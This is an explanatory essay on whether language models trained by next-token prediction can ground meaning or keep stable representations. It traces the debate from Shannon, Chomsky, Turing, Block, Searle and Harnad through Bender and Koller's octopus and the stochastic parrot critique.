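# Can Next-Token Prediction Ground Meaning or Stay Stable? The Critique of Language Models and the Evidence

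## Next-token prediction and the two claims against it

A large language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a document and returns, for each item in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built around such a model. Their developers first trained these models on a single task, predicting the next item in existing text from a large part of the internet.

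Critics draw two conclusions from that training. They argue that a system that has only predicted symbols has nothing to connect its words to what they refer to. They also argue that nothing in the training makes the system's internal picture of the world consistent or keeps its writing from drifting. Philosophers and language-model researchers dispute both conclusions, and since 2022 experimenters have been examining the internals of trained models to look for the picture that critics say is missing.

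Some of these arguments are older than language models and concern a wider class of machines, those that emit one discrete symbol at a time by a computable rule and that people judge by their output. "Turing-style sequence predictor" is a convenient label for such a machine, but a loose one, because Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence proposed judging a machine by its conversation and did not propose next-word prediction. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, ran the early experiments on guessing the next letter of a text.

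### Tokens, probabilities and the training penalty

A language model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", and that GPT-3 had one token for "940" but two for "941", which partly explains why language models struggle with long sums. GPT-2 had 50,257 tokens. Some current models have more than 200,000, according to Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, and each token enters the model as an identification number. In GPT-2, the number for "induction" is 14355. This use of numbers is a starting point for the suspicion that models deal in empty symbols.

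A program that only rates the next token may seem unable to rate a whole sentence. The chain rule of probability closes the gap. For three tokens (the upright bar means "given"):

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

Longer sequences add more factors. The chain rule is exact, so for any distribution over sequences, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the most tempting defence of the method. Producing text one token at a time therefore does not rule out any kind of text, including proofs and novels, though training may not find the predictor that writes them.

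Training reduces a penalty called log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Suppose a model assigns three successive tokens of a real text the probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the penalties are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.11, for a total of 3.10. By the chain rule, the probability of the whole passage is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045, and minus the logarithm of 0.045 is also 3.10, so lowering the total penalty is equivalent to raising the probability of the passage.

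Log loss also penalizes overconfidence. Suppose "The cat is on the" continues with "mat" six times in ten and with "sofa" the other four. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67, while a model that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 1.85. Average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. The formula has no term for truth, so if people often repeat a falsehood, the best predictor gives it the same probability it has in their writing. This is why Millière and Buckner say that models with no further training have no intrinsic preference for truthful language.

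### How a model computes and how it writes

Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier positions to each vector. For example, the vector for "it" can take in information from the noun "it" refers to. A small network then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The vectors computed along the way are the model's internal activations. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once.

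The computation at each step depends on the model's weights, of which GPT-3 had 175 billion. The weights start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them slightly to lower the log loss. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes this combination of transformer and next-token training as remarkably constant across most major models, whatever their size or data.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes the "bare-bones" model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution, which does nothing until somebody embeds it in a larger system. The simplest such system is a loop that picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The loop may always pick the most likely token, or it may sample at random in proportion to the probabilities, with a "temperature" setting that makes unlikely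 choices rarer or more common. When it samples, the same model can give different answers to the same question even though the underlying distribution hasn't changed. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, treats confusing the learned distribution with a particular sample as a persistent source of error about these systems.

In training, the model predicts each token from the true text that came before, a procedure called teacher forcing. But when it writes, it predicts from its own earlier output.

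Next-token prediction on a large body of text is only the first stage of training, called pretraining. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), Kelsey Piper showed how a model behaves after this stage by typing "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2. The model continued the sentence with an invented remark about a president who resigned under fire instead of answering the question. GPT-2 is small and old, and a stronger pretrained model would write a better continuation, but it would still be trained only to continue the words, not to treat them as a request.

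The reason is post-training, in which developers fine-tune the model on examples of instructions with good responses. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model predicts people will rank highly. Lin warns against picturing post-training as a removable filter on a neutral core, since it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Post-training also complicates the critique. In the blog post *polly wants a better argument*, segyges points out that the 2021 paper that named language models "stochastic parrots" defined them as systems trained on string prediction, a definition that no longer covers everything developers do to a model.

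### Objective, output and mechanism

"Just a next-token predictor" can refer to a language model's training objective, how it produces text, or its internal mechanism. The phrase correctly describes the pretraining objective and the way the model produces text, even after post-training. One reader, replying to Piper, correctly made the narrow point that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions, and that every language model still predicts tokens at every stage.

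The phrase "next-token prediction" describes what a model produces but gives almost no information about how the model computes it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) illustrates this gap with work by researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. The researchers found that the model represents its position in the line along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating those curves. Nobody could have inferred this mechanism from the training objective. The essay draws an analogy to evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction without making every human thought about reproduction. The analogy shows that an objective is not enough to infer a mechanism, but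 it gives no evidence about what any particular model has inside. The essay's suggestion that the inside "probably looks like a world-model" needs experiments to support it.

Transformers trained on next-token prediction also learn features that do not help predict the immediate next token, including information about tokens several places ahead. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines this result, which is puzzling because log loss gives a model an incentive to compute whatever helps with the immediate next token. The architecture allows models to learn such features because later positions use the activations of earlier ones, so the penalty on a later token also shapes what the model computes at earlier positions.

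Millière and Buckner call the general mistake the Redescription Fallacy. A critic describes a system in deflating terms (statistics, linear algebra, next-token prediction) and concludes that it cannot have some mental capacity. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. The conclusion follows only if nothing that fits the description could have the capacity, and critics have to argue for that.

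A bolder reply holds that the phrase stops being true even as a statement of what models are for. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare Play-Doh with WD-40. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner but is now a toy, because the manufacturer reworked it as one. WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people oil hinges with it, because nobody redesigned it for that use. They argue that post-training gives language models a new function, as the reworking did for Play-Doh. They also imagine one model that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the baseball model is bad on whisking eggs. The point about explanation seems right. The point about function matters less here, since a model can be for answering questions without understanding what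 its answers are about, and Grzankowski and colleagues set the question of meaning aside. They were criticizing an earlier paper by Shanahan, which said that tasks demanding intelligence can be "reduced to" next-token prediction. Shanahan has since disowned the reductionist reading and says that "cast as" would have been better.

### The grounding claim

Grounding is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it is about without relying on an outside interpreter. Critics argue that language models lack it.

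1. Pretraining gives a model sequences of tokens and nothing else, and penalises it only for the probabilities it gives to tokens.
2. From sequences of tokens alone, a system can learn only how tokens relate to other tokens.
3. Relations among symbols do not settle what any symbol is about. Something further has to tie the symbols to things, such as perception, action or an intention to speak of them.
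4. Therefore nothing ties the words of such a model to the world, and whatever meaning its output has comes from the people who read it.

Shanahan illustrates this with a pot of water. A person asked whether the pot is full can walk over, look in and report back. A simple text-only chatbot can produce any number of true sentences about pots, but it has no way to adjust what it says to the state of this one. He adds that this difference lessens as developers give a model images, then tools, then a robot body, so premise 1 describes a shrinking share of the systems in use.

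People disagree more about the other premises. One reason to doubt premise 2 is that people wrote the training text about the world they live in, so relations among tokens may carry much information about relations among things, and a learner might recover it. Against premise 3, some philosophers hold that a speaker can refer to things she has never encountered by belonging to a community whose words already refer.

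Millière and Buckner borrow a distinction between inferential competence, which covers definitions, paraphrases, synonyms and deductions, and referential competence, which covers recognising a chair or fetching the right hammer. Few people now deny that language models have considerable inferential competence. The grounding claim is about referential competence, so fluent paraphrase does not refute it.

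### The stability claim

The other argument grants the model whatever meanings one likes and asks whether anything holds them steady.

1. Log loss scores each prediction against the token that followed in that particular context.
2. Many internal arrangements can reach the same low loss, among them a patchwork of rules that each work in a narrow range of contexts.
3. Therefore low loss does not guarantee representations, beliefs or dispositions that stay the same when the wording or context changes.
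4. Pretraining scores a model only on continuations of existing text, whereas in use the model continues its own text, mistakes included.
5. Therefore low loss does not guarantee that a long output stays on course.

Step 3 concerns internal stability and step 5 concerns drift, and a model could have either problem without the other. Bachmann and Nagarajan observe that a model that goes wrong while generating text may still have learned a nearly perfect next-token predictor, in which case a program that checks each step and backtracks could correct the output. Such a program would not help a model whose knowledge was fragmented to begin with.

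Millière and Buckner give an example of the internal fault. A model prompted to act as a bird scientist tends to give correct information about birds, but the same model may write that birds are robots when prompted to act as a conspiracy theorist. The prompt changes the model's output distribution, so random sampling does not explain the difference. Pretraining encourages this change because real text contains both kinds of author, and predicting it well requires telling them apart. We cannot tell from the outputs alone whether one stable picture of birds underlies both answers.

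### "Cannot produce" and "does not guarantee"

The grounding claim is that prediction from text *cannot* produce a connection to the world, so one clear counterexample would refute it. The stability claim is weaker, because it is only that low loss *does not guarantee* stability. No number of stable models with low loss would refute that claim. Answering it takes either a theorem that low loss guarantees stability or evidence that low-loss models are reliably stable in practice.

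Both sides confuse the two claims. Critics turn *does not guarantee* into *cannot* when they argue that a model cannot be coherent because its loss has no term for coherence. Against this, *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) cites a proof that next-token predictors can approximate any function a computer can compute efficiently. Defenders make the opposite mistake when they treat what a predictor could represent as what a trained model does represent. Slogans make these mistakes easy. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the parrot charge, objects that the charge bundles several distinct claims. One is that a language model is only a table of transition statistics over long strings of tokens. The essay argues that critics who lose on one claim can move to another without acknowledging it.

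Neither claim settles whether a language model is conscious. A system might refer to things and represent them consistently without having any experience, and a conscious being might be inconsistent. The word "understanding" can confuse these issues, because some philosophers think understanding requires consciousness. Millière and Buckner avoid the word for a similar reason and speak of semantic competence. Lin keeps the word and argues that current models have functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, but lack the embodied, experiential understanding that people have.

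## 1948–1990: the objections that came before language models

### Shannon's artificial English

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) wanted to know how much capacity a telegraph or telephone line needs. He wrote that messages often have meaning, in that they refer to physical or conceptual things, but that this is "irrelevant to the engineering problem", since an engineer has to design a line that can carry whatever message the sender chooses. The probability of each message does matter, because a good code gives short signals to common messages. So Shannon treated written English as the output of a random process that picks one symbol after another, with probabilities that depend on the symbols already picked.

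He made samples to show how close such a process can come to English, using an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. Giving every symbol the same probability produced "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ", and using real letter frequencies produced "OCRO HLI RGWR". When each letter depended on the one before it, he got "ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE", and when it depended on the two before it, he got "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT". He then did the same with whole words. Choosing them by frequency alone produced a jumble, but making each word depend on the one before it produced "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

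Shannon made most of these samples with an ordinary book. For the letter pairs, he opened it at random and wrote down a letter. He then turned to another page, read until he met that letter again, and wrote down the letter that followed it. He repeated this step with each new letter. A language model generates text in the same kind of loop, with the model in place of the book. Each sample stayed coherent over about twice the range he had used to construct it, but he stopped at word pairs because the labour of going further was enormous. The number of possible contexts grows rapidly with their length. There are 729 possible pairs of preceding symbols and about 200 trillion possible strings of ten, most of which appear in no book.

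In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and supplied the right letter after each wrong guess. The subject got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right. Most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables. In the phrase "reading lamp on the desk", for example, the subject missed the "d" of "desk" but guessed the rest of the word. In another version, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and got 79 of 102 symbols on the first guess.

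Shannon pointed out that the list of guess numbers contains the same information as the passage. An identical twin of the subject would make the same guesses in the same order, so the twin could rebuild the text from the numbers alone. Because most of the numbers are 1, the list is easy to compress, so a good predictor can be used to compress text.

Shannon also used the guess numbers to estimate the entropy of English, which is the average uncertainty about the next letter. Entropy is the lowest average log loss any predictor could reach, and it is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

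| What the predictor uses | Shannon's estimate, in bits per letter |
|---|---|
| Nothing (27 equally likely symbols) | 4.76 |
| Letter frequencies | 4.03 |
| One preceding letter | 3.32 |
| Two preceding letters | 3.1 |
| Word frequencies | 2.14 |
| A person who knows the preceding 100 letters | 0.6 to 1.3 |

The last row is a range because guesses reveal only the order in which a person ranks the letters, and not how confident the person is. Suppose a subject is right on the first guess 80% of the time and on the second guess the other 20%. Perhaps every letter was an 80/20 choice, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. Or perhaps 60% of the letters were certain and the other 40% were a coin toss between two candidates, which gives the same guesses but an entropy of 0.4 bits. If qᵢ is the share of letters that the subject gets on guess number i, the general formulas are:

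lower bound = Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i

upper bound = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Shannon's figures for English are rough. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, point out that Shannon used only one subject. He also proved the lower bound only for an ideal predictor, though he calculated that this made little difference.

The experiment does not show what a good predictor has to know. Shannon wrote that speakers have an enormous implicit knowledge of the statistics of their language. But someone who guesses "desk" after seeing "reading lamp on the d" may be using knowledge of furniture as well as of word sequences, and Shannon had no way to separate the two.

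### Chomsky's sentence and Pereira's calculation

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky argued against the statistical approach by comparing "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognize only the first as grammatical. Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English conversation. He concluded that any statistical model would reject both as equally remote from English.

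This objection is sound for Shannon's book method, which can never produce a pair of words that the book doesn't contain, but Chomsky applied it to every statistical model. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out that this assumes a model must give zero probability to anything it has not seen. That is true only if the model's probabilities are simply the frequencies in its training text. Statisticians had already found that such models fit their sample too closely and predict new text badly. The remedy is smoothing, which reserves some probability for unseen events. Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed one of the earliest smoothing methods, which Good published in 1953, four years before Chomsky's book.

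Pereira then tested a small model on Chomsky's strings. The model doesn't link each word directly to the next. It goes through one of 16 hidden classes:

P(next word | previous word) = Σ P(class | previous word) × P(next word | class), summed over the classes

If one class comes to favour nouns, and adjectives usually lead to that class, then "green" can give "ideas" a reasonable probability even if the two words never appeared together. The training procedure itself finds whatever classes best fit the text. The classes also save memory. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table of word pairs has 100 million entries, while the class model needs about 320,000.

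Pereira trained this model on newspaper text and multiplied the word-to-word probabilities along each string. The grammatical string was about 200,000 times more probable than its reversal.

That refutes Chomsky's claim about what every statistical model must do with this pair, but it doesn't show that probability and grammaticality are the same. A long grammatical sentence about an unusual subject can be far less probable than a short ungrammatical phrase that people often type by mistake. Linguists still argue over how much of grammar probability can explain. Lau, Clark and Lappin proposed in 2017 that an adequate theory of grammar could be based on the probabilities of word strings, and *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, by Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, challenged their proposal. Pereira's result has no bearing on reference either, since both of Chomsky's strings are nonsense.

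### Turing's machine and the imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, discussed discrete-state machines, a much wider class than language models. Such a machine jumps between distinct states, and its current state and input determine the next one. Turing's example is a wheel that clicks through three positions, with a lever that can stop it and a lamp that lights in one of them. A short table describes everything the wheel can do. A digital computer is a discrete-state machine with vastly more states, and with enough storage and speed it can mimic any other discrete-state machine. Turing also allowed for computers with a random element, so a language model that samples its next token fits his description.

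Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and proposed replacing it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions.

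The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had already raised the objection that matters most for grounding. He said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, "not by the chance fall of symbols", and knew that it had written it. Turing gave two answers. The first was that, by this standard, we could be sure that another person thinks only by being that person. In practice we don't demand this of people, and follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". The second was that examiners already ask questions to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined a machine answering questions about its sonnet. When asked why it compared someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day, it replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The interrogator objects that Christmas is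 a winter's day, and the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up an "easy contrivance".

Turing's argument is about evidence. He did not explain what would make the machine's words be about winter, and he said he could answer his question without solving the mystery of consciousness. But he touched on both halves of the later critique when he distinguished two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault. An error of conclusion is a false statement, which can arise only when somebody attaches a meaning to the machine's output. A machine could work perfectly and type nothing but "0 = 1", so complete reliability in moving from state to state does not make its statements true or consistent.

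Turing also thought there were ways to teach a machine other than through text. Near the end of the paper, he suggested giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He thought researchers should try this as well as abstract activities such as chess.

### Block's lookup machine

Turing's reply to Jefferson relies on the idea that sustained, sensible answers are good evidence of understanding. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block attacked the stronger idea that giving sensible answers is all there is to intelligence. He first improved on Turing's game, because human judges are easy to fool. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", it gave one of its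 stock replies about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judge and defined the view he was attacking as the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

Block then described an unintelligent machine that has this capacity. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing, and he imagines a huge team of programmers listing all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine picks at random one of the listed conversations that begin with it and types the next line. After each further remark, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far. Every reply is sensible, yet Block says that the machine "has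 the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the wit in its replies is the programmers'. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

The machine would be impossibly large. Block assumes, for the sake of argument, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. A smaller design stores one reply for each sequence of remarks the interrogator might have made so far, but it still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies if the interrogator makes 50 remarks. Even if the interrogator could use only 1,000 sentences, the programmers would have to write a billion replies to cover the third exchange.

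Block answers that the machine's size doesn't matter, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and a single conceivable counterexample can refute such a claim. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later paper, objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. That objection requires some sign of the lack in the machine's behaviour, and Block designed the machine so that an hour's conversation would contain none.

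So behaviour alone does not determine the mechanism that produces it. Two systems could give the same answers to every question, one by thinking and the other by looking the answers up. This doesn't show that any real system works by lookup, and the size of the table is a strong reason to think that a language model can't do so for every question. GPT-3's 175 billion weights could not hold even a tiny fraction of it. But Block also mentions a hybrid, with a small store of conversations and a set of tricks like Weizenbaum's, which might do as well as most people do in a real test. This hybrid is much harder to rule out by size, and finding out whether a system works this way requires looking inside it.

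### Searle's Chinese room

One reply to Block's machine is that a better program would understand. The philosopher John Searle argued that no program would, however good its internal workings. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the example of a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger arrived burnt, the program can answer that he didn't eat it, even though that isn't in the story. Searle imagined following the program's instructions by hand.

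1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside pass in more Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols in the two batches by their shapes.
3. They then pass in a last batch, with rules for which shapes to hand back in response.
4. Searle doesn't know it, but the people outside call the original batch background knowledge, the next one a story and the last one questions. They call the rules a program and the shapes he returns answers.
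5. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker.
6. Searle still understands no Chinese. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so running the program is not enough for understanding.

Searle contrasts this with questions in English, which he answers because he knows what the words mean. From outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good. He concludes that anything that produces intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something, must have causal powers equal to those of the brain, and that designing programs is not enough to supply them. He does not deny that a machine could think, since he regards the brain as a machine.

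The systems reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that this missed the point. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he called the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy held that Jekyll does if he meets certain other conditions for understanding. A later letter to The New York Review of Books also accused Searle of misunderstanding the systems reply. The critics have found a real gap in Searle's argument. To get from "the man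 does not understand" to "nothing in the man understands", Searle needs the premise that a person must share in any understanding that goes on inside him, which McCarthy denies. But McCarthy's answer shows only that the process might understand. Defenders of the systems reply still have to say what the other conditions are and why a program meets them.

Defenders of the robot reply accept that a program shut in a room might understand nothing, and propose putting it in a robot that sees through a camera and moves its own arms and legs. Searle responds that this gives up the original claim by admitting that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He also denies that the robot would help. He imagines the man inside it, with some of the Chinese symbols coming from the camera and others driving the motors. The man would still only match shapes by rule, without knowing where the symbols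 come from or what they do. Searle's first point seems right, and in effect supports grounding. His second has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, because the robot's defenders never said that the man would be the one who understood.

### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned the Chinese room into a research problem. He asked how the meanings of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself, rather than depend on what the symbols mean to the people who interpret them.

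He illustrated the difficulty with a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. An English speaker would find it very hard to learn Chinese from the dictionary alone, though perhaps possible, since cryptographers have deciphered ancient languages. They succeed because they already know a language and something about the world, and can look for patterns that match. A learner with no first language would look up one string of marks and find only more marks to look up, however big the dictionary was. She would have to learn the meanings of some words in another way.

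Harnad's remedy is to connect a basic set of words to the senses. The system first forms iconic representations, copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors, which let it tell whether two things look alike. From these it extracts categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate one kind of thing from others, so that it can recognize a horse as a horse. He suggests that neural networks could learn those features from examples. The names of the categories are the elementary symbols, which the system can combine into descriptions. If "horse" and "stripes" are already grounded, it can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes and recognize a zebra the first time it sees one. Most words can therefore get their meaning from other words, as long as the chain of definitions ends in words connected to the senses.

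This design also answers Searle's version of the robot. Searle's man receives symbols that something else has already produced from the camera's images. Harnad's proposal concerns that earlier step, in which the shape of the image determines which category name applies and the man takes no part. It is less clear whether this step is enough for meaning. A detector that responds to horses may also respond to donkeys on a dark night, and something has to make the second response a mistake rather than part of what the symbol means. Harnad could appeal to feedback that corrects the detector, but then his account also depends on who or what supplies the correction.

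### Prediction or any program?

Only Chomsky's argument depends on prediction, because it concerns the probabilities a model assigns to strings of words. It also has the clearest refutation. Block's machine predicts nothing, and his conclusion applies to any system that people judge by its behaviour alone.

Searle's argument has the widest reach. He says it applies equally to ELIZA, to the language program SHRDLU and to "any Turing-machine simulation of human mental phenomena". If the argument is sound, it applies to a language model regardless of its training objective or post-training. Finding a detailed model of the world in the internal activations wouldn't answer it, since Searle could treat that as more symbols, but it would answer the suspicion that Block's machine raises about what is going on inside.

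Harnad's problem applies to any program that has only symbols to work with, whether or not it predicts them. A system with the right kind of sensors could avoid it. The problem bears most directly on models that learn from text alone. That is why Emily Bender and Alexander Koller could make a similar case in 2020 with a story about an octopus, and why Harnad later addressed chatbots.

None of these arguments supports the stability claim, which does depend on prediction.

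## 2020–2021: the argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Harnad's problem became practical after Google researchers released BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, in 2018. BERT set records on tests meant to measure language understanding. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) sampled papers from three major conferences and found that about 26% cited BERT. In *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), Julian Michael traces the argument over whether such models learn any meaning to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller set out the sceptical case in *Climbing towards NLU*, which won a prize at the field's main conference.

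### Meaning as a relation to intents

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. M contains the pair (e, i) if people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding means working out i from e. One expression can belong to many pairs. For example, "It's cold in here" may be a remark about the temperature or a request to shut the window. Both intents concern something outside language.

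Bender and Koller also recognize conventional meaning, which an expression keeps from one context to the next. Millière and Buckner call this linguistic meaning and contrast it with speaker meaning, what somebody wants to communicate on a particular occasion. Given this distinction, defenders of language models could accept that a model has no intentions of its own and still hold that it has learned what English sentences conventionally mean. Bender and Koller counter that conventional meaning must also connect to something outside language, for example through a way of testing whether a sentence is true.

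Bender and Koller argue that a language model cannot learn the relation between expressions and intents because its training gives it only the expressions. This argument needs a further premise, because a learner can sometimes work out one side of a relation from the other. Historians infer what people wanted from what they wrote, though, like Harnad's cryptographers, they already know a language and have experience of the world. Bender and Koller have to show that text carries too little evidence about intents for any learner to recover them, and they try to do this with a story.

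### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It cannot see the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict B's replies accurately and notices which words occur in similar contexts. Then it cuts the cable and begins answering A in B's place.

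The octopus handles small talk with little trouble. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented, and asks how B's attempt went and what might improve the design. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so it can't build the catapult. But B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so the octopus sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller say that if she is, it is because she alone gave the reply its meaning.

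Finally, A writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. They think the octopus gives itself away here, because a useful answer requires connecting words to real things, as well as some reasoning and inventiveness. They conclude that the octopus will eventually use language differently from someone who knows what the words are about.

The octopus story contains two arguments. The bear example supports the prediction that a learner with only text will sooner or later say the wrong thing. The catapult example is about meaning, and its argument would hold even if the octopus never made a mistake, because A would be supplying the meaning every time. Searle made only the second kind of argument, since he granted that the man in his room gives perfect answers.

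Critics object that Bender and Koller assume what they should show. Bender and Koller say that the octopus has no idea what A means, and its failure with the bear follows from that. But the question is whether a hyper-intelligent learner could work out from enough text what to do about a bear. The octopus also has unusually poor material to learn from. A and B already know what bears and sticks are and have no reason to explain them to each other, while people on the internet write encyclopedia articles about bears and instructions for making spears.

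Bender and Koller anticipated the reply that the world contains a great deal of text. They answered that people keep getting into new situations and forming new intents, so no collection of past exchanges could cover them all. That would defeat an octopus that only looked up old replies, like Block's machine, but not one that generalizes. People can test how far a learner can generalize from text.

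They ran such tests on GPT-2. When they gave it A's cry for help, it wrote about things associated with bears and sticks, but nothing that would have helped her. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. That prediction was wrong. In the same year, OpenAI researchers reported that GPT-3 answered two-digit addition problems with 100% accuracy when the prompt included a few worked examples. Current chatbots also give sensible advice about bears.

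A defender of the argument could say that, after post-training, chatbots are no longer pure language models. This is a fair point about the bear example but not about the arithmetic, because the original GPT-3 had no post-training. Another reply is that passing a test is poor evidence of understanding. Bender, Gebru and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from test questions and found that models had been relying on them. Those experiments are a good reason to distrust high scores, but researchers have to find the clue in each new case, and finding one in BERT's test questions tells us little about later models.

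The behavioural half of the octopus argument has done badly wherever it led to a definite prediction. A defender can always propose a harder emergency, but the prediction that a learner will fail "eventually" is hard to test unless the defender says when. The other half, about who supplies the meaning, is unaffected by these results because no answer the octopus gives could count against it. That half depends on what makes words refer to things, a question philosophers took up in detail from 2022.

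In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues also left the question open. They thought it far from obvious that such models could ever achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason why the models could not.

### The stochastic parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* made the sceptical view famous. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

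Bender and colleagues rely mainly on Bender and Koller for the claim about meaning, but they add an account of why people take a language model's output for meaningful text. Readers build a partial picture of the writer, including the writer's beliefs and wants and the knowledge they share. They do this even for writers they have never met, and out of habit when the text comes from a machine. On this view, the coherence of a model's text is "in the eye of the beholder". Their example is GPT-3's confident biography of the leader of a Russian mercenary group, which any reader would naturally take as somebody's attempt to inform them.

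The idea that readers project meaning onto a model's text is still current. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose calling this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They add a caution missing from the parrot metaphor, that this habit doesn't make every attribution of a mental capacity to a machine mistaken. Readers would see meaning in a text whether or not it had any, so their impression is weak evidence either way.

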